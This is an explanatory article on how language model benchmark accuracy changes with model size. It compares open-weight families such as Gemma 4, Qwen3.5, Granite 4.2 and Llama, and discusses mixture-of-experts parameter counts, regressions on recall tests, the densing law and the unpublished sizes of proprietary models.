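The newest model family isn't always the most useful for comparing sizes. According to release notes from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the August 2026 release Qwen3.8 has only two open sizes, 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. The team's latest family with many sizes is Qwen3.5, released in February and March 2026, which ranges from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 4 has five sizes and IBM's Granite 4.2 has three.

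Most models in these families are two to four times the size of the next smaller one, so the gains below are given per doubling. Each gain is the difference in points divided by the base-2 logarithm of the size ratio. Multiplying it by 3.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase in size.

### Scores by size

The first table uses two tests that all three developers report. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. The last column holds a different hard test for each family:

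- **Gemma 4:** BigBench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard.
- **Qwen3.5:** SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions from 285 fields.
- **Granite 4.2:** SWE-bench Pro, in which a model has to fix problems in real software.

The Gemma scores come from Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, and the Granite scores from IBM's, *granite 4.2 8b*. Qwen reports the scores of its 4B and 9B models, and AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B* reproduces Qwen's figures for the two smaller models in the family. The parameter counts in model names are rounded, sometimes by a lot. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) read the counts from the model files and found 4.7 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 4B and 3.7 billion in Granite 4.2 3B.

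| Model | Parameters | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | 60.0 | 43.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | 69.4 | 58.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.0B | 77.2 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | 85.2 | 84.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.75B | 42.3 | 11.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9B | 66.5 | 51.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7B | 79.1 | 76.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 82.5 | 81.7 | 58.2 |
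| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.7B | 67.8 | 54.8 | – |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8B | 74.0 | 64.1 | 19.1 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 30B | 77.6 | 66.4 | 33.3 |

The next table converts these scores into points gained per doubling. It leaves out the GPQA gain from Qwen3.5 0.8B to 2B because the 0.8B model scored 11.9, far below the 25% expected from guessing. That model probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions.

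| Step | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B to E4B | 9.7 | 15.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B to 12B | 5.5 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B to 31B | 5.9 | 4.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B to 2B | 18.0 | – | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B to 4B | 9.6 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B to 9B | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Granite 4.2 3B to 8B | 5.6 | 8.4 | – |
| Granite 4.2 8B to 30B | 1.9 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

In Gemma 4, the gain on GPQA drops sharply above 12 billion parameters, from 14 to 4 points per doubling of model size, while the gain on BigBench Extra Hard shows no such drop. Google used GPQA's Diamond subset, which has only 198 questions, so the GPQA drop is only about two standard errors. An independent index of several demanding tests also shows no slowdown. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives E2B, E4B and 31B scores of 15, 19 and 39 on this index, which is about 4 points per doubling from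 E2B to E4B and 7 from E4B to 31B.

Granite's GPQA scores level off at about 66, but Gemma 4 31B, a model of almost the same size, scores 84, so a limit of the test can't explain the plateau. Qwen3.5's gains shrink between 4B and 9B on all three tests, including SuperGPQA, where the 9B model still misses more than 40% of the questions.

Accuracy levels off more on easy tests as models grow. IBM reports that the 3B, 8B and 30B models of the earlier Granite 4.1 scored 86.9, 92.5 and 94.1 on GSM8K and 67.0, 73.8 and 80.2 on MMLU. Going by the sizes in the names, the gain per doubling of model size fell from 4.0 points to 0.8 on GSM8K but only from 4.8 to 3.3 on MMLU. From 8B to 30B, errors fell by more similar proportions, about a fifth on GSM8K and about a quarter on MMLU. Much of the difference in points arises because the 8B model already made few errors on GSM8K.

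Competition maths adds little evidence about how accuracy grows with size. IBM's *Granite* lists scores of 78.3, 86.7 and 89.2 for the three Granite 4.2 sizes on AIME 2025. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth about 3.3 points, more than the last gain of 2.5.

### Total and active parameters

A single parameter count describes the size of a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model needs two. The total count determines how much memory the model takes up. The active count includes only the parameters used for a given token and roughly determines the computation per token. Names such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B give both counts. That model has 25.2 billion parameters in total but only 3.8 billion active ones, because each token passes through 8 of its 128 experts, plus one expert that all tokens share.

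The table compares it with two dense models from the same family. The last column estimates the size of a dense Gemma 4 model with the same score, by drawing a straight line between neighbouring dense models, with size on a logarithmic scale.

| Test | 12B dense | 26B-A4B | 31B dense | Equivalent dense size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 23B |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 22B |
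| BigBench Extra Hard | 53.0 | 64.8 | 74.4 | 20B |
| Finding details in very long texts | 43.4 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 12B |
| Using tools in simulated customer service | 69.0 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 12B |

On knowledge and reasoning, 26B-A4B is nearly as accurate as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. On long texts and tool use, it does no better than a dense model half that size. Even on those tasks it scores well above E4B, which uses slightly more parameters per token, so judging it by active parameters alone would badly underestimate its accuracy.

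Qwen3.5 allows a similar comparison between its dense 9B model and 122B-A10B, which uses almost the same number of parameters per token but has about 13 times as many in total. According to logdew's unofficial blog post *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series*, the larger model scored 86.7 on MMLU-Pro and 86.6 on GPQA Diamond. Those scores are 4 to 5 points higher than the 9B model's, or little more than 1 point per doubling of total parameters. Another unofficial page, qwen-ai.pages.dev's *Qwen 3.5*, gives 87.8 and 88.4 for the largest model, 397B-A17B. Both tests are now of little use for telling these models apart.

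People comparing answers also see only a modest difference. Arena rates models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* shows ratings of 1404 for Qwen3.5 27B and 1450 for Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, so users should prefer the larger model about 57% of the time. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1451 for Gemma 4's dense 31B model and 1438 for its 26B-A4B model, each ±8 points.

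Studies of other tasks disagree about whether total or active parameters matter more. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. For mixture-of-experts models that had dense relatives, the classifiers were about as accurate as for a dense model with somewhat fewer parameters than the mixture-of-experts model's total. But Wang and Huang report that the dense Qwen3.5 4B beat a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on 18 tasks that required producing files. A different developer released the larger model, so its training may also have differed.

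*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared a dense 27B model with a 35B-A3B mixture-of-experts model in two Qwen generations. On the harder tasks, each solved 1 of 12 runs in Qwen3.5 and 4 of 12 in Qwen3.6. The mixture-of-experts models were five to seven times faster. With so few runs, the equal scores mean little. Qwen3.8 27B solved 4 of 12 runs at full precision and 8 of 12 with the same weights stored at lower precision.

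The "E" in the names of Gemma's two smallest models, E2B and E4B, stands for "effective" parameters, which leave out large embedding tables that the model only looks values up in. Including those tables raises the count from 2.3 to 5.1 billion for E2B and from 4.5 to 8 billion for E4B. With total parameters, the gain on BigBench Extra Hard falls from 25 points per doubling between E2B and 12B to 16 between 12B and 31B, whereas with effective parameters it rises from 13 to 16.

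### What else changes with size

Developers of newer families try to build the best model at each size rather than run a controlled experiment, so the training recipe may vary more between sizes than it did in Flan-T5.

One such change is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. These can include the probabilities the larger model assigns to many possible tokens, which provide more information than the correct token alone. The largest model in a family has no larger member to learn from. If only the smaller models benefit, the gap between sizes narrows, and accuracy can appear to flatten even though size would matter as much as before under equal training. Google used distillation in tuning Gemma 3, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a similar pretraining process for Gemma 4.

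A larger model may also be trained on more text, in which case part of its lead comes from the extra text. By the Chinchilla law, raising the training text from 1 to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.09, as much as going from Flan-T5 XL to XXL. Outsiders often can't correct for this, because developers don't always publish how much text they used. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

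Differences in later training are easier to document. According to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, all three sizes went through a first stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Only the 8B and 30B models went through another stage on software engineering, terminal use and search. IBM also gave the 30B model extra fine-tuning weighted toward software engineering. The 30B model's 14-point lead over the 8B model on SWE-bench Pro therefore measures the combined effect of size and extra training.

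Google added Gemma 4 12B after launching the family with four other sizes in April 2026. Unlike those models, it processes images and audio without separate components, so comparing it with E4B or 31B involves a change in design as well as size.

Microsoft's Phi-4 family shows how much later training can change the measured effect of size. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested standard and reasoning-trained versions of two Phi-4 model sizes on simple arithmetic.

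| Version | 3.8B | 14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.6 | 78.9 | 24.4 |
| Trained for long reasoning | 70.2 | 72.2 | 2.1 |

Reasoning training raised the smaller model's accuracy by 16 points and lowered the larger one's by 7. Size seems to affect accuracy a great deal among the standard models but hardly at all among the reasoning models.

### Basic arithmetic

The Phi scores come from a study of 53 models on 14 tasks, such as adding, sorting or finding the median of a list of numbers. Srivastava and colleagues generated new problems for each test, so models could not have memorised the answers. In most tasks the lists had 8 to 64 numbers, and each open-weight model attempted 42,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy for three families.

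| Size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6B | 21.3 | 50.0 | – |
| 1–1.7B | 43.0 | 70.2 | 16.3 |
| 3–4B | 45.8 | 81.9 | 42.5 |
| 7–8B | 61.4 | 82.1 | 48.8 |
| 14B | 63.7 | 86.5 | – |
| 32B | 72.9 | 84.1 | – |
| 70–72B | 74.9 | – | 75.4 |

Srivastava and colleagues say that accuracy starts to flatten at about 7 billion parameters. The two Qwen families support this. Up to 7 or 8 billion parameters, each doubling in size raised accuracy by about 10.5 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.6 in Qwen3. Above that size, the gains were 4.0 and 1.0 points. In Meta's Llama family, the gain per doubling fell only from 10.9 points to 8.5, and accuracy was still far from perfect at 70 billion parameters. The study did not include the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

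Even in Qwen2.5, accuracy grew unevenly with model size, rising by only 2.4 points from 7B to 14B and then by 9.2 from 14B to 32B. A study that stopped at 14B would have suggested that accuracy was leveling off.

Some mid-sized models beat larger ones. Qwen3 14B scored 2.4 points higher than Qwen3 32B, and the standard Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, beat every Llama and Qwen2.5 model. The Qwen3 result is weak evidence that larger size hurt accuracy, because each model's score varied by about 3 points across three sets of problems, which makes the difference about one standard error. The 32B model also followed instructions less reliably, at 93% against 99% for the 14B model. The prompt required answers in a particular format, so the 32B model may have lost some points for formatting rather than arithmetic.

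The researchers suggest that larger models accumulate competing habits, some of which help with benchmark problems but interfere with simple calculations. They did not test this explanation. Qwen2.5 models that scored over 95% on GSM8K scored below 75% on these tasks, which shows that high scores on word problems don't guarantee reliable arithmetic.

### Gemma 2 as an encoder

Gains can also be small because a score averages many nearly solved tasks. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) turned two sizes of Gemma 2 into encoders by switching them to bidirectional attention and adding a small output component to produce labels or scores. They then fine-tuned the models separately on each task. The table compares their results with those of T5 encoders on GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and its harder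 successor, SuperGLUE.

| Encoder | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 110M | 83.8 | – |
| T5 Large | 350M | 88.2 | – |
| T5 XL | 1.5B | 90.1 | – |
| T5 XXL | 6.5B | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2B | 89.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | 90.9 | 90.8 |

Going from 2B to 9B parameters added 1.7 points on GLUE and 4.9 on SuperGLUE, or about 0.8 and 2.3 points per doubling of model size. The largest T5 and Gemma encoders both score near 91 on GLUE, which suggests the benchmark has little room for improvement left.

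The larger SuperGLUE gain depends heavily on one small task. On WSC, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 73.1 to 90.4. The evaluation set has only 104 questions, so the rise amounts to 18 more correct answers, but it accounts for half of the total gain across the seven tasks. On the other six tasks, the average rose by 2.8 points.

GLUE and SuperGLUE both include RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The 2B encoder scored 87.0 on it in the GLUE results and 88.8 in the SuperGLUE results. This 1.8-point difference between runs is about as large as the difference between the 2B and 9B models' average GLUE scores.

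The 2B and 9B encoders ranked search results about equally well. On MS MARCO, a set of search queries with relevant passages marked, one standard ranking score was 0.446 for the 2B encoder and 0.445 for the 9B one, and another was less than 0.002 higher for the 9B encoder. Both scores have a maximum of 1, so neither model was close to it.

### Small gains per step and longer tasks

Progress on useful work need not slow when accuracy gains on short questions do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in accuracy matter much more when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result.

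As with answers of several tokens, if each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, a model that never corrects a mistake completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

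Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point but makes the task a model can complete ten times longer. When accuracy *p* is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Each time the error rate falls by the same proportion, the length grows by the same factor, even while accuracy appears to level off.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion, with no written reasoning.

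Every model except the two 4B ones was nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer. The improvement with size didn't appear to diminish, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. Combining several outputs from a smaller model did not reproduce the benefit of a larger one.

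Even Qwen3 32B, the best model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The formula predicts 69 turns for a model that stays 99% accurate on every turn. Lasting 15 turns corresponds to an average of about 95.5% per turn, so a forecast based on Qwen3 32B's near-perfect first turn would be far too optimistic.

The main objection to the formula is that step errors are not independent and accuracy does not stay constant. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. With an entirely correct history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Making the models larger did not remove this effect.

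Dependent errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model never fails on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 50% of tasks with 69 steps. It actually completes 62%, because its failures are concentrated in the harder half. A model that could notice and undo its mistakes would also finish longer tasks. The formula explains why small gains can matter, but measuring how long a task a model can finish requires testing it on whole tasks.

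Written reasoning mattered more than size in some of the experiments. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. When models received several words in a single turn, no model that answered directly could reliably add more than six numbers, including Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. GPT-5 with reasoning added more than 2,100.

The experiment used one artificial task, and success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. In developers' results, larger models do much better on some tasks with many steps but not on others. From 8B to 30B, Granite 4.2 gained 7.4 points per doubling in size on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 1.9 on MMLU-Pro, though the larger model had extra training for software work. Qwen3.5 9B scored 66.1 on a test of calling software functions, and the 4B model scored 50.3. On a planning test,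 the 9B model scored 18.0 and the 4B model 17.6. On simulated customer service, the 4B model was slightly ahead, 79.9 to 79.1.

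## Regressions of accuracy on size across many open models

A single open-weight family has only a handful of sizes, so one odd score can make its curve appear to bend. Researchers therefore often pool models from several developers, plot each model's score against the logarithm of its parameter count *N*, and fit a straight line:

score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*

The slope *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in size. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average score.

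A high R² doesn't show that size caused the gains, because the models also differ in family, release date and training data. The slope of the fitted line overstates the effect of size if the newer, better-trained models in a sample are mostly larger, and understates it if they are mostly smaller.

### Recall of scholarly references

A test of memory gives the clearest case of continuing gains. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. The researchers gave credit for correct details, deducted it for contradicted ones, and multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic. Scores below are out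 of 100.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked it against human judgements. Its results matched 94.4% of 301 ratings, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

The main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Recall grew linearly with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.794. Refitting the line to the published scores gives a slope of about 26 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and models typically fall about 10 points above or below it.

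| Family | Scores by size | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1B: 7.8; 8B: 32.2; 70B: 60.7 and 44.6; 405B: 63.8 and 70.3 | 22 |
| Gemma | 4B: 8.2; 12B: 11.3; 27B: 22.0; 31B: 32.6 | 24 |
| Mistral | 24B: 30.9; 123B: 36.4; 250B: 56.0 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 5.4; 14B: 22.7; 32B: 28.5 | 37 |

(Where a size has two scores, they belong to different versions of the model.)

Accuracy differs greatly between families at the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 points higher than Qwen3 8B, about the gain the pooled line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters. Llama models generally lie above the line, and Gemma and Qwen models below it. Four of the six largest models are Llamas, which makes the pooled line steeper than the lines fitted separately to Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Qwen3's line is steeper still, but it is fitted to three models, the smallest of which recalled almost nothing.

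R² also depends on the range of sizes. For the eight models between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the slope is still about 21 points, but R² falls to 0.28. Size matters almost as much within that range, but differences between families make its effect harder to see.

The pooled scores show no flattening. Accuracy rises by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size up to 32 billion parameters and by 22 from 70 billion up, though the second slope is imprecise because it is based on only six models. Within the Llama family, whether accuracy flattens at the top depends on which 70B model is used. With Llama 3.1 70B, the gain per tenfold increase falls from 30 points between 8B and 70B to 4 between 70B and the standard 405B model. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 16 points lower, and using it instead would raise the gain between 70B and 405B to 25 points per tenfold increase.

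### How often a topic appears in training text

Models also recalled more about topics on which more has been written. Nobody outside the developers can count how often a topic appears in the training text, so Smith and colleagues used the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a public index of research. They fitted one S-curve to size and topic together:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19

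Here *P* is the parameter count in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. Under this formula, a tenfold increase in the number of works raises the score about as much as doubling the model's size. The table shows the formula's predictions for two of the topics.

| Topic | Works | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 26 | 58 | 81 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 6 | 19 | 42 |

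From 70B to 405B, predicted accuracy rises by about 30 points per tenfold increase in model size on both topics. This is slightly less than the gain from 8B to 70B for climate change, but twice that gain for voter registration. The same models' accuracy can therefore appear to be levelling off on a well-covered topic while still rising faster with size on an obscure one.

The S-curve has a lower R² than the straight line (0.599 against 0.794) because it predicts 384 separate scores, one for each model on each topic. The straight line predicts 16 averages, in which much of the variation between topics cancels out. Size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in the separate scores, and topic frequency for another 18%.

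The references fit this account, as larger models could recall less famous papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the standard 405B model. Eight of the nine political science references from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them in, so the facts interfere with one another. More parameters would reduce the interference, and more mentions in training would strengthen each fact. This explanation motivated the formula, but the study didn't test it directly. The number of works is also an imperfect measure of training frequency, since a larger literature contains more facts as well as more repetition. The study tested only one kind of fact, references, using one prompt in English.

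### Total parameters and active parameters

When Smith and colleagues added mixture-of-experts models, plotted by total parameters, the straight-line trend held across 28 models with an R² of 0.712. The largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and scored 84.7, the highest of all 38 models.

Total parameters also seem to predict recall better than active ones. For the 12 mixture-of-experts models in the study, a line fitted to the published scores has an R² of about 0.75 for total parameters and 0.65 for active ones. With only 12 models, that difference is weak evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a bigger gap on a different test of factual knowledge, with an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. A model has to store a fact somewhere among its experts, but it needs only a few of them to answer any one question.

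Written reasoning, by contrast, did not reliably improve recall. In the references test, it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 5.4 to 10.7 but lowered the 14B and 32B models' scores by 5 and 7 points.

### Cybersecurity certification questions

The same kinds of models produce very different results on exam questions. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions for four professional certifications in networking and security. Average accuracy rose with size, but some small recent models matched much larger ones. The table shows the average over the four question sets next to the reference-recall scores.

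| Model | Parameters | Certification questions | Recall of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 54.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | 69.7 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small | 24B | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 68.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 69.6 | 63.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 77.2 | 57.0 |

(The two studies used slightly different versions of Mistral Small, 3.1 and 3.2.)

Qwen3 14B did as well as Llama 3.1 405B on the certification questions but scored 41 points lower on recall. Recognising the right option requires less stored detail than producing a complete reference, and a model can often rule out wrong options by reasoning. The gains from size therefore depend heavily on the task.

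In Llama 3.1, accuracy on certification questions rises by about 15 points per tenfold increase in model size between 8B and 70B, but by less than 2 between 70B and 405B. Kimi K2 scored higher, so the 405B model had not reached the maximum possible score. Llama 3.1 405B also gained little over the 70B model on recall, so the plateau may come from how Meta trained the largest model.

These comparisons are rough, because the four sets contain only 200, 141, 53 and 43 questions. The standard error of a model's average is about 2.6 points, which is too large to rank Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 405B by their scores. Keppler and colleagues took the questions from public exam-preparation websites, and newer models may have been trained on more of them, which would make small recent models look more capable than they are.

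Newer models weren't always better, either. Gemma 3 27B averaged about 55, while the older Gemma 2 27B averaged 59, so release date is only a rough guide to training quality.

Keppler and colleagues also divided each set into easy, medium and hard thirds. On the hardest questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial systems, accuracy barely changed with model size, and even the largest models scored below 40%. They conclude that size alone doesn't give models this specialised knowledge.

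The way they chose the hard questions weakens that conclusion. They ranked questions by average accuracy across the models they tested, so the hardest third are questions that most models, including many large ones, got wrong. Any questions with remaining errors in the answer key would also tend to be in that third. A third of that set is only about 18 questions.

### The size needed for a given score

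Some researchers reverse the regression and ask how large a model has to be to reach a given score, and how quickly that size has fallen. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

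To estimate effective size, they first trained small reference models and fitted a power law relating loss on the correct answers to parameters and training tokens. They then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to benchmark scores, using other trained models as well. Running the two steps backwards converts a score into a loss and then into a parameter count, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

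The highest density available among 29 base models (models without instruction tuning) doubled about every 95 days, as measured on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in 2025 covers 51 models and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls to about an eleventh in a year.

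One pair of models from the certification test shows a similar fall. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, averaged 53.8, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.0 a year later with about a ninth of the parameters. But many other pairs would show a slower or faster fall.

The law has several weaknesses:

- **Small reference models:** the largest one in the loss fit had about 0.8 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, so its effective size of some 27 billion lies more than 30 times beyond that range.
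- **Best models only:** the trend follows the densest model at each date. It doesn't describe the typical new model, and Llama 3.1 405B had a high score but a fairly low density.
- **Inflated scores:** Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, which would make newer models look denser.

Under this law, a larger model could still score higher than a smaller one trained in the same way. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better training text. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers spent more on training to get the same score from fewer parameters.

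### Obscure facts as an exception

The model size needed to recall obscure facts has hardly fallen. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known university was founded, mainly to estimate the undisclosed sizes of proprietary models. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.910).

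To test whether newer models were more accurate at the same size, Li added release date to the regression for 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. In the same kind of regression on developers' published scores, the trend varies between tests.

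| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Li argues that better training can compress reasoning skills into fewer parameters but can't compress arbitrary facts, such as founding dates, which a model has to store. The low figure for SimpleQA fits this argument, though it comes from only ten models.

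In an online post about an earlier version of the study, Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the time analysis with controls for developer and model family, and the trend stayed close to zero. They object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The earlier version's code scored the models differently from the method described in the text, and when Benjamin and Lawrence used the described method, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815. Li has since changed the scoring.

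The remaining close fit between size and accuracy comes partly from how Li built the test. Li sorted the questions into seven levels according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Accuracy follows a different S-curve on each level, rising per tenfold increase in size by 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. Averaging curves that rise at different sizes produces something close to a straight line, so a test with evenly spread difficulty can show steady gains even though accuracy levels off on each part. The references test involved no such selection, so its straight line is stronger evidence.

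### Compute and shared abilities instead of size

Part of the apparent progress at a fixed size comes from more training. Llama 2 70B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Llama 2 70B is about nine times as large, but the two models used similar training compute and got almost the same score on the certification questions.

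Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use compute in place of size. They collected benchmark scores for about a hundred public models and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. They treat these combinations as shared abilities. Within each family *f*, an ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

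ability = *θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f

The method gives each family its own slope *θ*_f and starting level *ν*_f, so it models the differences between families instead of treating them as scatter around one line. An S-curve then relates the abilities to accuracy on a new task. These curves, fitted to weaker models, predicted the scores of stronger ones on several tasks where accuracy had seemed to jump suddenly. The method needs no new training runs. Because it uses scores, it can also include models of unknown size when predicting accuracy on one task from scores on others.

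The estimated abilities cover only what the underlying benchmarks test. Kimi K2 beat Llama 3.1 70B by 9 points on certification questions but scored 4 points lower on recall, so an ability derived mostly from exam questions could predict recall badly. If developers have trained models on benchmark questions, the shared ability will partly measure that too. Compute is also hard to establish when developers don't publish their token counts, and the six-operations estimate leaves out the compute for reinforcement learning and for any larger model used for distillation. The fitted lines describe the models that developers chose to build, so they can't show by themselves the effect of changing only the size or only the data.

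### Extending a fitted line

Like the power law for loss, these regressions are much less reliable outside the range of the models used to fit them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides an example, although it measured probabilities rather than accuracy. The study tested agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. When a call fails, the system usually adds the call and its error message to the text the model reads next. Gumaan measured how this changed the probability that the model would repeat the call.

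All six models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to repeat the failed call. This increase was generally smaller in larger models, and a line fitted to it against the logarithm of size had an R² of 0.64. The line would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, about 22 times the size of the largest model tested. When Gumaan refitted the line leaving out one model at a time, the zero point ranged from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan includes the 37.6 billion figure to warn readers against relying on it.

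Even that range understates the uncertainty, because every refit assumes a straight-line trend. A standard 95% confidence interval for the slope, calculated from the six published averages, runs from just below zero to about twice the fitted value. The data are therefore also consistent with an effect that stays the same at every size, in which case the line would never reach zero.

The recall formula has the same problem. On school dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 90 would require a model with about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion. The largest model used to fit them had 405 billion.

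## Proprietary models whose size is not published

Plotting accuracy against size requires a parameter count for every model, but the developers of the leading proprietary models don't publish one. In October 2026, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues) stated that the sizes of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not public. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) describes the sizes of GPT, Claude and Gemini models as typically undisclosed. One likely reason is commercial, since, as Nikolić (2026) points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, a parameter count would help outsiders work out what a model costs to run.

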